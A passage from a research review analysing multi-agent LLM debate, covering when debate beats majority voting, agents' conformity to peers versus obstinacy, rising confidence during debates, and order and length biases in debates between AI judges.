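| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

The vote without debate has the best average for both models. But most of its lead with Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, both averaged about 73%. Three GPT-4 agents also did about equally well with or without debate, with differences of less than two points on four tests.

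Debate can do worse than a vote without debate, even when the average belief stays flat. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time, because their errors partly cancel. If debate makes the agents unanimous without changing the average, they are all right or all wrong together. The vote is then right only 60% of the time, a drop of eight points, although no agent has become less accurate on average.

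Majority voting amplifies bias when the agents are most likely to give a biased answer. If each agent independently picks a biased option 60% of the time, a majority of five agents will pick it 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 agents 85% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote nearly always selects the right answer, but they assume that the agents are most likely to give the right answer. A neutral debate before the vote would reduce the amplification.

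The method used to extract answers from the agents' text can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On school mathematics, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an extraction method from earlier work. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some early reported gains from debate may therefore reflect tidier formatting. In another comparison, *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks, and none consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies.

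### Is the average really flat?

Choi and colleagues also tracked the agents' average accuracy from round to round and describe it as essentially flat, which was true on several tests but not on formal logic. Qwen agents scored 80.2% on medicine in both round 1 and round 5. Between the same rounds, they went from 79.0% to 78.7% on one of the common-sense tests and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, which had 126 questions. If the share of right answers on a typical question shifted by 0.3, chance would move the average by about 0.3/√126, or 2.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of nine points.

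The series may also leave out the largest change. It starts at round 1, but in the paper's formulas the agents give their first, independent answers in round 0. A single Qwen agent scored 81% on arithmetic, while the debating agents averaged 54% in round 1. If the series and the formulas number rounds the same way, the first exchange caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the flat part of the curve comes after it.

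A more direct test supports the theorem. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same point and compared the average accuracy after those runs with the accuracy before them. In three successive rounds with each model, the two never differed by more than 2.3 points.

A flat average can also hide a lot of movement in both directions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain over voting into three parts:

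gain = H × R + U × I − V × L.

H is the share of questions on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and R is how often debate recovers that answer. U is the share on which no agent is right at first, and I is how often debate still finds the answer. V is the share on which the vote is right, and L is how often debate makes it wrong. Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions. If debate corrects the vote on five questions that at least one agent had right at first, finds the answer to one that no agent had right, and makes the vote wrong on six of the 70, the gain is zero even though the outcome changed on 12 questions.

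Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 3B gained little from debate, as the theorem predicts, but the newer Qwen3 4B did gain. Its average accuracy was 74.8% with four debating agents and 71.6% with a vote of 20 independent answers. Much of that gain came from 60 questions on moral scenarios, where accuracy was 50% with debate and 30% with voting. On the other seven tests, it averaged 78.3% with debate and 77.5% with voting.

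### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that every answer counts as one unit of evidence. Real agents weigh their own answers differently from those of others, but among identical agents this alone would not make the average belief drift, since every answer has the same chance of being right. The average drifts only if an answer's weight depends on its content. If right answers came with better arguments and each counted double, the average belief in the example would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 in one round. If answers that fit the model's bias counted double, belief in the biased option would rise by the same amount.

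*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) models an agent that privately critiques the debate after reading it and adds its own evidence to the counts. The average belief in the right answer rises if this evidence favours that answer more strongly than the agent's current belief does. A critique that reflects a default view would push the average towards that view instead. Choi and colleagues' model has no term for private evidence, so it cannot produce the drift seen when unanimous agents change their minds. In their model, an agent that starts with a count of zero for an answer, and hears only from agents in the same position, will never give that answer.

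For the average to stay still, the agents also need to hold their beliefs about equally firmly. Suppose one agent has counts of 90 and 10 and another has 1 and 9. Their beliefs, 0.9 and 0.1, average 0.5. After they hear each other, their expected beliefs are 0.89 and 0.17, and the average rises to 0.53. The firmer agent moves less, so the average shifts towards its view. If the firmer agent is also the more biased one, debate will strengthen the bias on average, even though every answer counts equally.

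Who hears whom matters in a similar way. Choi and colleagues show that the condition can fail for an agent in a ring of four, where each agent hears itself and its two neighbours. Suppose all four start with counts of 1 and 1, and only agent 1 answers correctly. Agents 1, 2 and 4 then have a belief of 0.4, while agent 3, opposite agent 1, has 0.2. Because agent 3 hears more confident neighbours, its expected belief rises to 0.25. The expected beliefs of agents 2 and 4 fall to 0.375, so the expected average stays at 0.35. Individual beliefs drift towards one another, but the group's average is not expected to move as long as every agent is equally firm and has the same number of listeners.

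Finally, the theorem needs a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that a story or a poem has no such list, and that a judge's score for quality isn't a count. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that debate improves creative work, but this isn't evidence that it does. When Choi and colleagues had agents summarise 30 news articles, the best agent's scores for overlap with reference summaries changed little over three rounds.

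### When agents infer a shared concept

Another theory assumes that agents do more than count. According to Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), a model first infers a concept, meaning an underlying reading of the question, and then writes an answer that fits it. The other agents' answers serve as clues to the concept. After a round, the agent's support for a concept is proportional to

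prior belief in the concept × fit of the question × fit of answer 1 × … × fit of answer n,

where "fit" means how likely the question or answer would be if the concept were the right one.

Multiplying has a much stronger effect than adding to a count. Suppose the five agents with a belief of 0.6 have only two concepts to consider, a true one and a mistaken one, and each answer is twice as likely under the concept it fits as under the other. The odds in favour of the true concept start at 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Every right answer doubles them and every wrong answer halves them.

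| Right answers out of 5 | Chance | New belief, counting | New belief, shared concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The average belief now rises from 0.60 to 0.69 in one round. By the same calculation, a starting average of 0.4 would have fallen to 0.31. When agents infer a shared concept, debate therefore tends to push them further towards whichever concept they already favour. This helps when most of them read the question correctly, but it entrenches the error when most misread it.

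Estornell and Liu focus on the second case. They define a model as having a misconception if a wrong concept seems to fit better than the true one for most questions that come from the true concept. They prove that the group's expected accuracy falls as more of its agents share the same misconception. Adding agents is unlikely to help, because models trained on similar data tend to have similar misconceptions. With enough similar answers in the prompt, an agent's response depends only on the concept behind those answers, not on the question.

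Hu and colleagues use nearly the same equation to prove that debate beats voting. Their result differs mostly because they assume that, for every agent, the question fits the true concept better than any other concept. This rules out misconceptions of the kind Estornell and Liu describe. Hu and colleagues also assume that at least one agent's first answer clearly reflects the true concept.

Hu and colleagues prove that this single right answer raises the group's expected accuracy in the next round compared with having none. But belief can still fall well below where it started. In the table, it drops from 0.6 to 0.16 with one right answer out of five, and to 0.04 with none.

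Both papers also treat the agents' answers as independent once the concept is fixed. But copies of one model often make the same mistake, so an agent that multiplies their answers together counts that mistake several times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases or copying may violate the independence assumption.

In their own tests, across six sets of judging and reasoning tasks, debate did better than voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, worse in six and equally well in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 77.8% with voting to 81.8% with debate on LLMBar, a test of judging how well answers follow instructions, while Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 81.8% to 74.0% on the reasoning test BIG-Bench. The Llama result is a problem for the theory because voting's high score means that right answers were common at the start, so the absence of a correct first answer cannot explain most of the loss.

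Estornell and Liu varied how many of 11 answers agreed and found that a model was more likely to repeat the shared answer when more of them agreed. On three of their four tests, debate also helped less when the agents' first answers were similar. Debate among six GPT-3.5 agents raised accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%, but the comparison was with single agents, so a vote without debate might have produced much of that gain.

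Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the theories of Choi and of Hu are compatible. In their account, debate neither helps nor hurts on average when similar agents exchange answers evenly, but it corrects errors when one agent contributes a clearly right answer. Estornell and Liu's work on misconceptions adds a third possibility, in which debate makes the group worse on average.

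### Switching from right answers to wrong ones

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that accuracy fell in most of their debates. They formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared each group's vote on its first answers with its vote after two rounds of debate. They tested ten combinations of models on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each result is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

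| Group | Common sense (%) | General knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

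Accuracy fell on common sense in all ten combinations, on general knowledge in seven and on mathematics in four. It changed by less than a point in the GPT-4o-mini groups, as it would in a neutral debate. The losses were largest in groups of the weaker models.

The vote can become less accurate even if the martingale theorem holds, because agents that come to share their errors lose some of the benefit of voting. Tracking how individual agents change their answers is a better test of the theorem. In a neutral debate, as many agents should switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right, even if most start out right. Wynn and colleagues found that more switched from right to wrong, and that agents were more likely to give up right answers in the second round than in the first.

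An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely the more agents did. Wynn and colleagues see this as a sign of social influence. It probably is in part, but when only one agent is right, the question is usually hard, and that agent might have changed its answer anyway. Without a no-discussion control, the size of the social effect is unclear.

Wynn and colleagues also tried to make agents prioritise correct answers over agreement. Political scientists have found that people's answers to factual questions show less partisan bias when they earn money for being correct, so the researchers told the agents that each correct answer would earn a fixed payoff and that their goal was to maximise the total. The incentive did not significantly reduce the number of switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases the number went up.

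The promised payoff may have failed because it was too weak, since the agents never received anything. The shared-concept account suggests another reason. An agent that treats two matching answers as evidence will switch to them because it is trying to be right, so a reward for accuracy gives it no reason to stop and doesn't help it tell good evidence from a shared mistake.

Some agents, however, seem to go along with the majority without fully giving up their first view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models after agents had dropped a correct answer to join a unanimous majority. Answering each question required an intermediate fact. In three of the four models, the agents that gave in still represented the fact behind their original answer, alongside the one behind the majority's. Strengthening the representation of the original fact restored the first answer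 in two Qwen models but not in Gemma. An agent's stated answer can therefore lock in while the agent still holds information that supported a different one, which a single count for each answer cannot represent.

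## How agents weigh their own answers against those of others

In the belief-count model, an agent gives every answer it reads the same weight, whoever wrote it. Real agents can err by adopting an answer because another agent gave it, or by keeping one because it is their own. If all the agents are copies of one model, neither is a good reason, because who wrote an answer doesn't affect how likely it is to be right.

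Suppose agent A gives a biased answer and agent B an unbiased one. In each round in which they disagree, A switches to B's answer with probability a, and B switches to A's with probability b. If both switch, they have only swapped answers and the disagreement continues. Adding up all the possible sequences, the pair ends up agreeing on the biased answer with probability

b / (a + b).

If both agents switch to the other's answer half the time, each answer wins half the time. If B switches 80% of the time and A only 20%, A's biased answer wins 80% of the time. Deference spreads a bias when the agents that hold it defer less than the others do. If both agents switch only 5% of the time, neither answer has an advantage, but because they switch so rarely, there is a 61% chance that they still disagree after five rounds and the bias remains uncorrected.

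### Conformity and obstinacy

*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), by Choi, Zhu and Li, who also proposed the belief-count model, measures conformity and obstinacy in cases where an agent and a peer gave different answers in the previous round. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The two can add up to less than 1 because the agent can also give a third answer.

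To explain the difference between them, the researchers let an agent add w_peer to its count for the peer's answer and w_self to its count for its own, instead of adding 1 to each. This gives

conformity − obstinacy = (count for peer's answer − count for own answer) / total + (w_peer − w_self) / total,

where the first two counts are from before the update and the total is from after it. The first term is the belief difference, which is how much more the agent already believed its peer's answer than its own. The second is the effect of identity.

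For example, an agent might start with a count of 3 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's, with w_self = 1 and w_peer = 2. Adding the weights raises both counts to 4, out of a total of 8. Conformity and obstinacy are then both 0.5, so the agent appears even-handed. But the belief difference is −1/8 and the identity effect is +1/8. The agent initially favored its own answer, and the extra weight it gave its peer's answer exactly cancelled that preference.

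Among copies of one model, differences in belief should average out to zero, because each agent is as likely as its peer to hold the answer the model favours. Any consistent gap between conformity and obstinacy then comes from identity, that is, from whether an answer is the agent's own or its peer's.

### Deference is the commoner error

Choi and colleagues ran groups of five identical agents in which each agent heard from one other agent. They tested the groups on GPQA (graduate-level science), the professional medicine questions in MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. The table shows conformity minus obstinacy in the first debate round, with and without labels marking the agent's own answer.

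| Model | Science | Medicine | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
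| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

With labels, agents took their peer's answer more often than they repeated their own in 18 of the 20 cases. The clearest exception was Mistral on mathematics, where agents repeated their own answer 53.5% of the time and took their peer's 23.3%.

Copies of a strong model seldom disagree, so some of these figures probably rest on few cases. On medicine, GPT-OSS scored 0.618 for conformity and 0.382 for obstinacy, which would match 34 and 21 cases out of 55. If agents had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. Chance cannot explain the gap of 0.608 between conformity and obstinacy for Qwen2.5 32B, whose agents took their peer's answer 80% of the time and repeated their own 19%.

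The wording of the prompt may contribute to agents' deference to their peers. The standard prompt contains an agent's own latest opinion, then the opinions of "other agents", and an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" in an updated response. An agent that interprets this as a request to take the others' advice would score high on conformity even if it did not trust its peers more than itself.

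Measures of conformity can include answer changes that would have happened without a peer. Hao and colleagues excluded these by counting only agents that had kept their answer when asked to reconsider alone. Of these agents, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer after seeing the others' answers but not their reasoning. After the researchers adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's first answer, agents that started with a wrong answer adopted an available right one 33% of the time, while those that started with a right answer adopted a wrong one 24% of the time.

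### Removing the labels

To remedy this, Choi and colleagues propose deleting the labels and showing the answers in random order. For Qwen2.5 32B on medicine, this cut the gap from 0.608 to 0.024. They call the difference between the gaps before and after the change the identity bias coefficient.

This coefficient can be misleading for identical agents. Without labels, nothing should distinguish an agent's own answer from its peer's, so the expected gap is zero whatever the model's tendencies. Any remaining gap is due to chance or a flaw in the set-up, and subtracting it can distort the result. Llama's coefficient on medicine is 0.307, about twice its labelled gap, only because its unlabelled gap happened to be −0.157. Mistral's unlabelled gap on mathematics is also −0.157, but this is harder to attribute to chance, because a model that is often wrong at mathematics should have produced many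 disagreements to average over.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether agents can recognise their own style, because two copies of one model write in the same style and a copy that sees only the text has no memory of having written it. Recognition could matter when the agents run on different models. The closest test gave agents on a single model different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer. With the labels removed, the gap was between 0.055 and 0.083 for the three models tested, so agents leaned slightly towards the peer and showed no sign of favouring their own style. Different models might be easier to tell apart than different personas.

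Removing labels left accuracy largely unchanged in the three models for which Choi and colleagues compared it. This fits the martingale theorem, under which giving peers' answers more or less weight does not change the expected accuracy of identical agents. Removing labels can raise average accuracy only if agents then get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Qwen2.5 32B showed some sign of such an improvement on medicine. With the labels removed, right agents gave in to wrong peers 64.3% less often, while wrong agents accepted right answers only 14.9% less often. Suppose that every disagreement included one right answer, and that the agent and its peer were equally likely to hold it. These reductions and the conformity rates would then imply that agents ended up right in about 62% of disagreements with labels and 77% without. But the published rates are consistent with only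 about 125 disagreements among 1,360 pairs of answers, so the improvement would add less than two points to overall accuracy.

Labels occasionally help an agent keep a right answer. Choi and colleagues examined five cases in which a Llama agent kept a right answer with labels and lost it without them. In four of these, the agent without labels weighed all the answers evenly and was persuaded by a wrong one.

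Other studies also found little effect on accuracy. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), anonymity changed accuracy by at most one or two points on three sets of questions. Hao and colleagues tried to stop agents from adopting their peers' answers, without knowing which answers were right. This reduced both helpful and harmful changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of a related label, the name of the model each peer runs on. Three agents scored political statements on scales from −2 to 2, read one another's scores and reasons, and revised their scores. When names were visible, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved about 0.2 points towards their peers' average, and agents running GPT-5.2 moved about 0.65. Hiding the names changed the movement by less than 0.1 points in every group, and none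 of the changes was statistically significant, so names explain little of the movement. Some of the movement may not be deference, since an agent whose first score was unusually high or low by chance would tend to score closer to the others when it scored again.

### From the first round to the second

Choi and colleagues measured the identity effect again in the second round and found that it had grown. Under their formula, it should shrink if the weights stay constant. In the example above, the total count rises from 8 to 11 in the second round, so the effect falls from 1/8 (0.125) to 1/11 (about 0.09). Either the difference between the weights grew, or the two rounds measured different kinds of disagreement. The questions on which agents still disagree after one exchange may be those where their beliefs are weakest and labels matter most.

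Two rounds are too few to show a long-run trend, and one would be hard to measure because few disagreements remain in later rounds. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three agents for twelve rounds. By the end, 94–99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered without hearing one another.

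It is also unclear how adding more peers affects the bias. In the formula of Choi and colleagues, each additional disagreeing peer adds to the identity effect, and they write in their main text that the bias can compound. But when they gave Qwen2.5 7B agents four disagreeing peers instead of one, the measured effect was smaller on every test. An agent outnumbered four to one probably gives up its answer with or without labels, so the labels have less effect.

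### When agents favour their own answers

Batra and colleagues tested labels more directly and got the opposite result. They took a prompt in which an agent disagreed with a peer and swapped the two texts, so that each appeared under the other's label. They made the agent answer immediately and measured the odds of it choosing one answer over the other. Labelling a text as the agent's own multiplied the odds of the agent choosing that text's answer by 2.1 for Qwen3.5 9B, 3.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Gemma 4 E4B. Moving the agent's own slot to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

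Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. Three other differences might matter. Batra and colleagues measured the agent's preference before it wrote any reasoning, whereas Choi and colleagues counted answers given after reasoning. In the study by Batra and colleagues, each agent also had two peers instead of one, and many of the questions concerned morality or safety.

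Both errors can also occur in one model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the model changed its answer 39% of the time when the first was visible and 85% when it was hidden.

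In a separate test with easy questions about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model rejected the planted answer about three quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying the visible answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's confidence with what probability theory prescribes. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. The agent's confidence should become

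(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's changes in response to opposing advice were on average 2.6 times as large as they should have been. A change that much larger would take the agent in the example from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Gemma usually gave in even to advisers described as no better than chance, unless its confidence was above 77%. It gave supporting advice close to the right weight.

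When the model could see its first answer, the two errors nearly cancelled out. After opposing advice, its confidence was 0.09 too high on average, compared with 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden. An agent can therefore favour its own answer and overreact to contradiction at the same time, and small changes in the prompt may determine which error is larger. This could reconcile the results of Choi and Batra, although neither study tested it.

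Labels describing a peer's reliability also affect its influence. Batra and colleagues introduced a peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions. Depending on the model, the odds of adopting the peer's answer were 1.8 to 6.7 times as high when the peer had a strong record rather than a poor one, and 1.0 to 2.2 times as high when it was a professor rather than a member of the public. A biased agent with an undeserved good reputation could therefore spread its bias more easily.

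Choi and colleagues likewise found that agents did not especially defer to a doctor persona on medical questions. Agents adopted the doctor's answers in 12 of 23 cases (52%) and a general assistant's in 9 of 14 (64%), but these samples may be too small for the comparison to mean much.

### Rising confidence in one's own side

The more confident Gemma was in its first answer, the less often it changed it. If confidence rises over a debate, agents should therefore become harder to correct. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured how confidence changed during debates between agents that had to defend assigned sides.

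Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two sides wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's speech until the next round. After each speech, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two sides' ratings should average 50.

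The researchers ran three more sets of debates in which each model faced a copy of itself and knew that its opponent was equally capable. In one set, they also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, they showed each side the other's ratings.

| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against another model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Against a copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
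| Against a copy, told 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Against a copy, ratings visible | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Average confidence rose in every set of debates. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished more than 75% sure of winning. Good arguments can justify more confidence on one side, but only if the other side's confidence falls by the same amount.

The order of events may partly explain why the ratings were high, but it does not explain why they rose. Each model gave its rating just after making a speech that its opponent had not yet answered. This one-speech advantage stayed the same in every round.

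The rise may come from writing speeches for one side rather than from hearing the opponent. Prasad and Nguyen did not test models writing speeches without an opponent, so they could not separate the two effects. The ratings also concern winning, and an agent can expect to win with a position it would not otherwise express. The ten models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

When Prasad and Nguyen told models to think about both why they would win and why their opponent could, average confidence rose by 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1, instead of by about 11. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled, when it was actually a copy of itself, limited the rise to 6.7 points.

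Confidence can also rise when agents are free to change sides. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), pairs of agents with different personas debated moral questions and rated their position from 1 to 5. The probability the model gave its chosen rating was higher at the end than at the start, whether or not the choice had changed. This measure does not rely on self-reported confidence, such as a stated percentage. The result suggests that debate can increase confidence in a newly adopted view as well as in an original one.

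Giving confident agents more influence is a risky way to correct a bias. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, agents' second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than those given with 60–70% confidence.

A confident agent can still be persuaded. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and a model that defended its answer against criticism did not lose confidence. But in 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

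## Bias in debates between AI judges

An AI judge facing a critic must also weigh its own answer against the critic's. In Okawa's experiments, judges favoured answers from their own model. Ma and colleagues tested four other biases in debates between one judge and one critic, and concluded that debate amplifies all four.

In these debates, the judge scores each of two answers from 1 to 10 and can revise its scores in each of three rounds of criticism. Round 0 is the judge's verdict before it reads any criticism. Smaller models often failed to criticise, so Ma and colleagues strengthened the critic's instructions until every model criticised consistently.

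### Four changes that should not matter

The tests come from CALM, a collection of bias tests that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, designed for single judges. Each test changes one feature of the prompt, for both judge and critic:

- **Order:** the two answers swap places.
- **Length:** a padded version, with little added substance, replaces the second answer.
- **Reported majority:** the prompt adds that most people prefer one of the answers.
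- **Prior reasoning:** the prompt asks the agents to work through the task themselves before judging.

The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Suppose a judge compares five pairs of answers, A and B. With A shown first, its verdicts are A, A, B, tie, B. With B shown first, they are A, B, B, A, B. The verdicts match on the first, third and fifth pairs, so the consistency rate is 3/5, or 0.6.

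On the second pair, the judge chose whichever answer came first. On the fourth, a tie became a win for A. The consistency rate counts each as one change, so a move from 8–7 to 7–7 lowers it as much as a move from 8–4 to 4–8. *mimeo* (2026) adds that when ties are possible, the rate expected by chance depends on how often a judge awards them. A debate that only brought the two scores closer could therefore change the rate.

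The prior-reasoning test is the least clear measure of bias, because a judge that reverses its verdict after thinking the problem through may have corrected a mistake. Ye and colleagues found that most judges became more accurate when they reasoned first. A reversal when the answers swap places is clearer evidence of bias, since at least one of the verdicts must be wrong.

### The drop after one exchange

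Ma and colleagues used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 439 pairs from CALM in which people had preferred one answer. They tested nine pairings of judge and critic using four models. The table shows order consistency on MT-Bench when the judge was R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The second column gives each critic's order consistency when it judges alone.

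| Critic | Critic alone | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.814 | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.617 |

Consistency fell in the first round in all 72 combinations of pairing, bias and question set. The average drop was about 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.066 to 0.100. It was largest for prior reasoning (0.089 to 0.133) and smallest for the reported majority (0.029 to 0.060).

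These intervals are probably too narrow, because four of the nine pairings share the same judge and therefore the same round-0 verdicts. Still, the drop is almost certainly real, since it occurred in all 72 cases.

After the first round, consistency hardly changed. The interval for the change between rounds 1 and 3 excludes an average recovery of more than about 0.02. Ma and colleagues also tested each bias separately. Of the eight changes they tested in the later rounds, only one was statistically significant, a recovery of about half a percentage point in the majority test between rounds 2 and 3 (p = 0.044). If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result.

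### More bias or more noise?

Ma and colleagues interpret the drop in consistency as growing bias. But consistency would also drop if a judge's verdicts became more erratic, even if it favored the first or longer answer no more than before.

The amount of noise needed is modest. Suppose that the judge never awards ties, that its order consistency before the debate is c, and that the critic makes it reverse a random share s of its verdicts, independently in the two orders. A pair of matching verdicts still matches if the judge reverses both or neither, and a mismatched pair becomes a match if the judge reverses exactly one. The new consistency is

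c × [(1 − s)² + s²] + (1 − c) × 2s(1 − s).

Reversing 8% of verdicts at random would lower consistency from 0.772 to 0.696, the rate with R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B as its own critic. Reversing 21% would lower it to 0.594, the rate with DeepSeek-V3.

AI judges sometimes reverse their verdicts when challenged. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine models to make judgements, such as whether a text was toxic, and then disputed their verdicts. A single scripted challenge changed 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts, 26% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's and 32% of GPT-5's. Repeating the question, adding a meaningless string of characters or reordering the material changed 2–9% of verdicts. The researchers had picked items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates may be lower on ordinary questions.

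The noise would have to enter mostly in the first round. If the judge randomly reversed another 8% of its verdicts in each later round, consistency would keep falling, to about 0.64 and then 0.60, but it stayed at 0.70. A critic that overturns the judge's weakest verdicts in the first round and few afterwards would fit the results better. In *Jagged Judges*, repeating one mild challenge for ten turns similarly had almost no further effect after the second turn. However, when another model adapted its arguments to the conversation, judges kept abandoning verdicts, about half of them by the tenth turn. The critics in Ma and colleagues' debates could also adapt, so three rounds may be too few to show that the effect has stopped.

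Differences between critics also suggest that bias is not the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest order consistency of the four models when judging alone, but caused the largest drop as a critic. Llama was almost as consistent alone and caused the smallest drop. The critics ranked the same way on the CALM pairs. If critics passed on their own order bias, the most consistent ones should have caused the smallest drops. The size of the drop may depend more on how forcefully a critic disagrees, although Ma and colleagues did not measure this.

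Noise is still a problem for anyone who relies on the verdicts. In *Jagged Judges*, when judges changed their verdicts under pressure, they mostly moved away from the correct label. This is partly to be expected, since each challenge argues against the judge's current verdict, and most of those verdicts are correct if the judge is usually right.

### Telling bias from noise

A directional measure shows which position gains when verdicts change. For order bias, it compares how often a judge picks whichever answer comes first in both orders with how often it picks whichever comes second. Suppose that before a debate, swapping the answers changes 24 of 100 verdicts, with 17 favouring the first position and 7 the second, a net lean of 10. After the debate, swapping changes 32. If these split 21 to 11, the net lean is still 10 and the extra changes look like noise. If they split 25 to 7, the net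 lean is 18 and the bias has grown.

Single judges often favour one position. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose the first answer in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons on average, and the second in both for 4.2%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in Ma and colleagues' debates, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Some of the inconsistency in round 0 is therefore probably bias, but these results don't show whether bias also caused the increase in round 1.

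A judge can show little overall preference for the first or second answer even when order biases its verdicts on many questions, because those biases can point in different directions. GPT-4.1-mini, the other judge in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is not significantly different from half. But when the researchers examined each question separately, the order of the answers significantly affected its verdicts on 24 of the 29.

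A repeat-run baseline would catch these cases. The researcher runs the same prompt twice without changing anything and measures how often the verdicts agree. Ye and colleagues included this baseline for single judges. Confusingly, they call it the consistency rate, and use "robustness rate" for what Ma and colleagues call the consistency rate. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract one from the other:

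excess = agreement between identical runs − agreement after the change.

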